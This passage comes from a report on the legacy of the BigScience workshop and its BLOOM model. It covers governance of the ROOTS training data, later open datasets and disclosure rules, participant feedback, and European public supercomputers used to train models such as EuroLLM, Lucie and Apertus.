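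PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation, supports BigScience's kind of licence. McDuff and colleagues quote it as preferring very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage". The quotation doesn't show that PEReN got the idea from BigScience.

### Rules for the training text

BigScience left ROOTS out of the licence because it was a collection of other people's text. Yacine Jernite and colleagues proposed separate rules in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022). They divided responsibility among several parties:

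- Custodians, such as archives and publishers, control a collection of text.
- Rights holders have a legal claim to what is in it. They include authors and people whose personal details appear in the text.
- Hosts store the collection and give model developers access on agreed terms.

BigScience proposed a scheme in which text collections could stay with hosts in different countries, while an umbrella organisation would coordinate the hosts and set common standards. A custodian could negotiate the terms of use or withdraw the text later. Developers usually copy everything into one large collection, after which the people behind the text have little say in how it is used. BigScience also drafted a template contract for the scheme, the Data Provider-Host Agreement.

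ROOTS only partly followed the scheme. Because of the Jean Zay deadline, the volunteers assembled a single collection for training instead of waiting for a network of hosts. The part from the general web crawl had no custodian to negotiate with. The software that blanked out personal details looked for recognisable patterns, a method that misses a medical history told in ordinary prose.

The scheme had more effect after training. BigScience withheld more than half of the datasets from direct download, partly to honour agreements with custodians. In 2023, participants released a public search tool for all of ROOTS, including the withheld datasets. It finds exact phrases or similar passages and shows short extracts, so a writer can check whether BLOOM was trained on a particular text. But deleting that text from ROOTS would not remove its influence on BLOOM. BigScience would have to retrain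 the model, and people would still have copies of the old weights.

### Later datasets and disclosure rules

BigCode, BigScience's follow-up project on code, gave individuals more control. In 2022 it released The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code from GitHub, with a tool that let programmers check for their work and ask for its removal. People who download The Stack agree to update their copy so that removals take effect. BLOOM's licence had similarly asked users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. The Stack's rules are good evidence that BigScience's approach to data survived the workshop. Opting out still puts the burden on programmers, who must first learn that the collection exists.

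More recent open collections avoid such negotiations by choosing text that anyone may reuse. The French company Pleias released Common Corpus in 2024, with about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed or public-domain material. EleutherAI and its partners followed in 2025 with the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of similar text. Both include code from BigCode's dataset, The Stack, but neither adopted BigScience's network of data custodians and hosts.

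Legal risk is a more likely reason for the change than BigScience's example. Books3, the part of EleutherAI's Pile that Meta used for LLaMA, consisted of 196,640 pirated books. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Jewitt and colleagues report that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

BigScience played a more direct part in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. In early 2024, volunteers studied four systems, including BLOOM, and voted on which components a developer must share. Their votes put training data in the "maybe required" group, and the final definition lets developers withhold data that they cannot legally share. This exception explains how BLOOM could come so close to passing with much of ROOTS unavailable. The votes do not show that BLOOM's example decided the rule.

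The link to European law is weaker still. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites. BigScience had already documented ROOTS in more detail, dataset by dataset. But the Act does not credit BigScience, and its stated purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It does not require developers to reach agreements with custodians or offer a public search tool.

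## What participants thought afterwards, and public compute in Europe since

BigScience's organisers wanted other groups to learn from their methods as well as their releases. In their December 2022 retrospective, Akiki and colleagues hoped that the workshop would offer "a blueprint, or at least an inspiration", and also described what had gone wrong. BigScience had depended on free computing time from the French state, so it could serve as an example to governments as well as to researchers.

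### The closing survey

The organisers surveyed participants at the end of the project, and 24 people answered. That is about 2 per cent of the 1,200 who had registered and under 7 per cent of the 365 whose contributions the organisers could trace.

Respondents rated the project very highly, and most thought it had met almost all its goals, if imperfectly. They were happy with communication within their working groups but much less happy with communication between groups. Latecomers had trouble finding their way around so many groups and channels. Some respondents disliked the dominance of English. For a future project, they asked for more steering, more money and the chance to join earlier. Almost 70 per cent, or about 16 people, said they would take part in a follow-up, and nobody ruled it out.

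The high ratings are weak evidence of how the other 1,200 felt, because people who had lost interest had little reason to fill in a closing survey. The organisers also described the ratings without giving scores. The complaints are more useful because they came from people who otherwise liked the project.

*Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) helps explain one of these complaints. It draws on interviews with community leaders to compare BigScience with two other volunteer communities. One of them, The Turing Way, writes a data science handbook that newcomers can contribute to at any time. BigScience's groups had hard deadlines, so the work open to a newcomer depended on the project's stage.

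The leaders also told Ding and colleagues that many members only "lurk", reading messages and listening to meetings without contributing. They considered this a normal way to explore a community. The roughly 800 people who registered but left no trace in the released work may therefore have got what they wanted. But the study relied on leaders' accounts, and two of its five authors had also co-written the BigScience retrospective.

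### What the organisers would have done differently

BigScience never became a legal entity. The organisers considered founding one, which could have raised money and hired staff, but setting it up would have taken too long. The informal arrangement made it easy for people in industry to join, since they did not need their managers to approve a formal partnership. Companies with powerful legal departments found it harder to take part. BigScience also had no way to pay contributors or cover expenses such as licensing fees, so every task depended on the time volunteers could spare.

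Hugging Face filled the gap with its own staff. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. They report that 12 to 45 people worked full-time on BigScience, and that most of Hugging Face's employees took part in some way. If those numbers held for a year and each person cost €100,000, the labour was worth €1.2 million to €4.5 million. This rough guess suggests that the company's contribution was of the same order of magnitude as the state's computing grant.

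This support gave Hugging Face a great deal of control. Only its employees dealt with the administrators of Jean Zay, and its chief scientific officer had the final say on decisions. Even so, a developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience had been run "by committee", and that this took a lot of work and time. The developer thought a committee that has to guide dozens of people ends up looking for compromise instead of agreement. EleutherAI also consults its community, but a core team decides what goes into its main software libraries.

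The project was large by choice. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model, using a filtered version of an existing collection such as OSCAR. This would have defeated the purpose of bringing other disciplines and language communities into the work. Each added question made the project harder to plan, because many questions depended on the answers to others. Two Hugging Face employees, one of them part-time, managed the programme. The organisers strongly recommend that future projects put significant resources into such roles early on.

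### Projects that followed

Hugging Face applied some of these lessons in BigCode, a project with a narrower subject that it launched with the software company ServiceNow in September 2022. A BigScience organiser told Linåker and colleagues that BigCode had more direction from the start and fewer experimental working groups. The survey respondents had asked for more direction, though the organisers may have reached the same conclusion themselves.

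Other groups also continued after the workshop. BigLAM began working with libraries, archives and museums, and the European Commission funded a consortium on models that combine speech and text. Researchers and engineers from the Russian company Yandex developed Petals, which lets volunteers pool their computers to run BLOOM and other large models. Yandex Research says the project came out of BigScience.

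BigScience did not produce the series of large models that its organisers had planned. Hugging Face called BLOOM "the seed of a living family of models" when it was released. TechTalks' *BLOOM can set a new culture for AI research* (2022) questioned how the workshop would pay for successors as training costs rose. Developers added languages to BLOOM after most of the workshop's projects had ended, but BigScience never trained a larger replacement.

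The workshop's people and records probably had more effect than its organisation did. According to Linåker and colleagues, contributors took code, infrastructure and techniques from BigScience to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Hugging Face also used what it learned to develop its model-hosting site and software libraries. A developer at the Allen Institute praised the training logs for BigScience's BLOOM and Meta's OPT as "hundreds of pages of everything that can go wrong". This is good evidence that an outside team used BigScience's work, although the developer gave Meta's logs equal credit.

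Cohere's non-profit research arm later ran a project much like BigScience to build Aya, a family of multilingual models. More than 3,000 people contributed, while paid staff set the pace and deadlines. Some BigScience participants had moved to Cohere, so a direct influence is plausible, but the interviews do not establish one.

### What the Jean Zay grant was worth

In the *Nature* article *Open-source language AI challenges big tech's models*, Gibney (2022) valued the computing grant at US$7 million, more than twice Hugging Face's estimate of €3 million. For 5 million hours of GPU time, the estimates work out at $1.40 and €0.60 an hour. The higher figure may reflect commercial prices and the lower one the cost to a public computing centre, but neither Gibney nor Hugging Face explains the calculation.

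The final training run used only 1.08 million of those hours, worth about €650,000 at the lower rate or $1.5 million at the higher one. BigDATAwire's *BLOOM Large Language Model Breaks Down the Walled Garden* (2022) gives the grant in CPU-hours, probably by mistake, since the founders had applied for GPU time.

BigScience also affected France's purchases of computing hardware. A BigScience organiser told Linåker and colleagues that an administrator of the Jean Zay supercomputer had originally invited Hugging Face to stress-test it. The project's supporters then lobbied for more government investment in GPUs to train BLOOM. In late 2021, GENCI announced an extension of 52 servers with a total of 416 A100 chips. ActuIA named BigScience among the research projects that the new servers would make possible.

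BLOOM's final run occupied 48 of those 52 servers. This is the clearest link between BigScience and public spending on computing power. But because it concerns the machine used to train BLOOM, it gives little evidence about whether BLOOM persuaded governments to pay for later projects.

### Official reasons for buying more

France's next extension was much larger. President Emmanuel Macron announced support for generative AI in June 2023, and GENCI received €40 million to expand Jean Zay. GENCI's chief executive, Philippe Lavocat, said this equalled everything previously invested in the machine. The money bought 1,456 NVIDIA H100s, which are faster than the A100s used for BLOOM. The extension multiplied the machine's peak computing power for AI by 13.

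The CNRS, the national research organisation that operates Jean Zay through IDRIS, announced the purchase in March 2024. It justified the spending by citing international competition and the need for "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under French control, but did not mention BLOOM. GENCI's *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024) described the first projects on the new chips. It did not mention BLOOM either, although Hugging Face was among the companies running those projects.

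BLOOM did appear in a proposal from inside GENCI. Two weeks before Macron's announcement, Stéphane Requena (2023) presented slides outlining a "sovereign" language service based on "Bloom (and others)". Researchers and businesses would have used it to train and run models through GENCI and the French cloud company OVHcloud. Requena was building on a project he had helped start, so his slides do not show that BLOOM changed ministers' minds.

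French policy had causes other than BigScience. Jean Zay opened in 2019 as part of an earlier national AI plan. According to a public report published by Vie publique, the state invested €1.1 billion between 2023 and 2025 in the second phase of its AI strategy, which aimed to spread AI through the economy. By then ChatGPT had made generative AI a political priority in many countries. France would probably have expanded Jean Zay without BLOOM, though the successful training run gave officials evidence that the machine could handle such work.

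Researchers have cited BLOOM more directly. Linåker and colleagues recommend that governments donate or subsidise computing time for public-interest models, and give BLOOM and the Swiss model Apertus as examples. This acknowledgement comes from academics and a Hugging Face employee, not from a government.

Calls for a "CERN for AI" are harder to credit to BigScience. In 2018, three years before the workshop began, the European research network CLAIRE proposed a central AI facility modelled on CERN. BigScience also compared itself to CERN, but it tested only part of the idea. It relied on volunteers and temporary use of a shared computer, whereas CERN has permanent staff, its own machines and long-term funding from member states.

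### Later models trained on public machines

Several European teams have since trained open-weight models on public supercomputers. The last column of this table gives the approximate amount of arithmetic used in training, calculated as $C \approx 6ND$ and scaled so that BLOOM is 1.

| Model | Public computer | Organisation | Parameters | Training tokens | Licence for the weights | Training arithmetic |
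|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | Volunteer workshop led by a company | 176 billion | 366 billion | RAIL | 1 |
| EuroLLM-9B (2024) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | Universities and companies, with EU support | 9 billion | 4 trillion | Apache 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Lucie (2025) | Jean Zay, France | The company Linagora and the OpenLLM-France consortium | 7 billion | 3 trillion | Apache 2.0 | 0.3 |
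| Apertus (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Apache 2.0 | 16 |

All three later teams trained smaller models on far more text, in line with the research that had made BLOOM's design look outdated. They also chose an open-source licence over BigScience's RAIL. Apertus is the closest to BLOOM in ambition, and its developers published their code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Training it took about 16 times as much computation as training BLOOM, so public institutions can now support much larger training runs than BigScience's.

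Lucie has the most direct connection to BigScience, since its developers used an enlarged version of the same computer. GENCI reports that they trained it on 512 H100s over three months. But using the same computer does not show that Linagora took its plan from BigScience.

The German project OpenGPT-X shows why resemblance to BigScience is weak evidence of its influence. The project's researchers wrote their grant proposal in 2021, before BLOOM existed, because they wanted an open and reproducible version of GPT-3, which was also BigScience's reference point. OpenGPT-X later produced Teuken-7B, which covers all 24 official EU languages and took 800,000 GPU-hours to train, not counting experiments.

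Computing centres have their own reasons to host such projects. Poland's Cyfronet was building a new supercomputer, Helios, and needed to test it, so it approached the SpeakLeash Foundation, a non-profit that develops Polish models. The offer closely resembles Jean Zay's invitation to Hugging Face, as both centres had new hardware to test and found developers who lacked computing power. Cyfronet could easily have had the idea independently.

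### Whether paid consortia work better

OpenGPT-X had the clear responsibilities that BigScience's participants had found lacking, and it did not rely on volunteers' spare time. The German economics ministry funded it, and a grant agreement divided the work among ten research centres, universities and companies, so partners knew from the start who would do each job. TU Dresden, for example, handled evaluation.

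A volunteer could join BigScience in a day, but a consortium has to agree on its partners and their tasks before it starts. Developers at AI Singapore, a government-funded programme that makes models for South-East Asian languages, told Linåker and colleagues that most outside contributions required a contract. They also said that many partners did far more than their contracts required.

Consortia can also be slow. BigScience released BLOOM 17 months after applying for computing time. The OpenGPT-X consortium released Teuken-7B in November 2024, about three years after its proposal. This comparison supports the BigScience organisers' fear that a formal structure would have made them miss their slot on Jean Zay, although the projects differed in too many ways to blame paperwork for all of the extra time.

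Payment probably solved the problem of unpaid work, and fixed roles should have reduced the need for one company to rescue deadlines. It is unclear whether partners communicated better, because Linåker and colleagues interviewed only one person from OpenGPT-X. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed project that began in February 2025 with 20 organisations and a budget of €37.4 million, will be a harder test because it must coordinate twice as many partners as OpenGPT-X did.

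### What public compute can achieve

Even the larger grants are small compared with what companies use. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on more than 16,000 H100s, about 11 times the number added to Jean Zay that year. Jean Zay is also shared among many research projects. GENCI counted nearly 1,700 in 2025, in fields from biomedical research to self-driving cars.

The resulting models trail those of the leading companies. In January 2025, Linagora took Lucie's public chatbot offline within days of its launch after users mocked its wrong answers. Grants of this size are not enough for Europe to match American and Chinese companies.

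Supporters of public models also want them to be open and to cover languages that companies might neglect. The OpenGPT-X interviewee argued for openness on the grounds that taxpayers had paid for Teuken's computing time and should get something back. Public projects also train researchers, which matters in countries with few specialists. A SpeakLeash developer doubted that Poland had many people outside the team who could train a large model.

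BigScience offers some support for the argument about training, since its contributors took their skills to other employers. But some of those employers were private companies, so part of the public investment subsidised industry. French officials may not mind, because GENCI presented it as a success that companies ran about 10 per cent of the projects on Jean Zay's new H100s but used close to a third of the computing time.

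One objection to the argument about languages is that developers can instead take a company's open-weight model and train it further on local text, which takes much less computing than training from scratch. AI Singapore did this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma after first building a model of its own, and SpeakLeash started from a Mistral model. A national supercomputer can support many such projects at once.

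Its weakness is that developers depend on the company that made the original model. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that he could not apply for a Llama licence because he was in mainland China. The original training data also still shapes adapted models, and the company may not disclose it. BigScience's founders had the same complaint about GPT-3.
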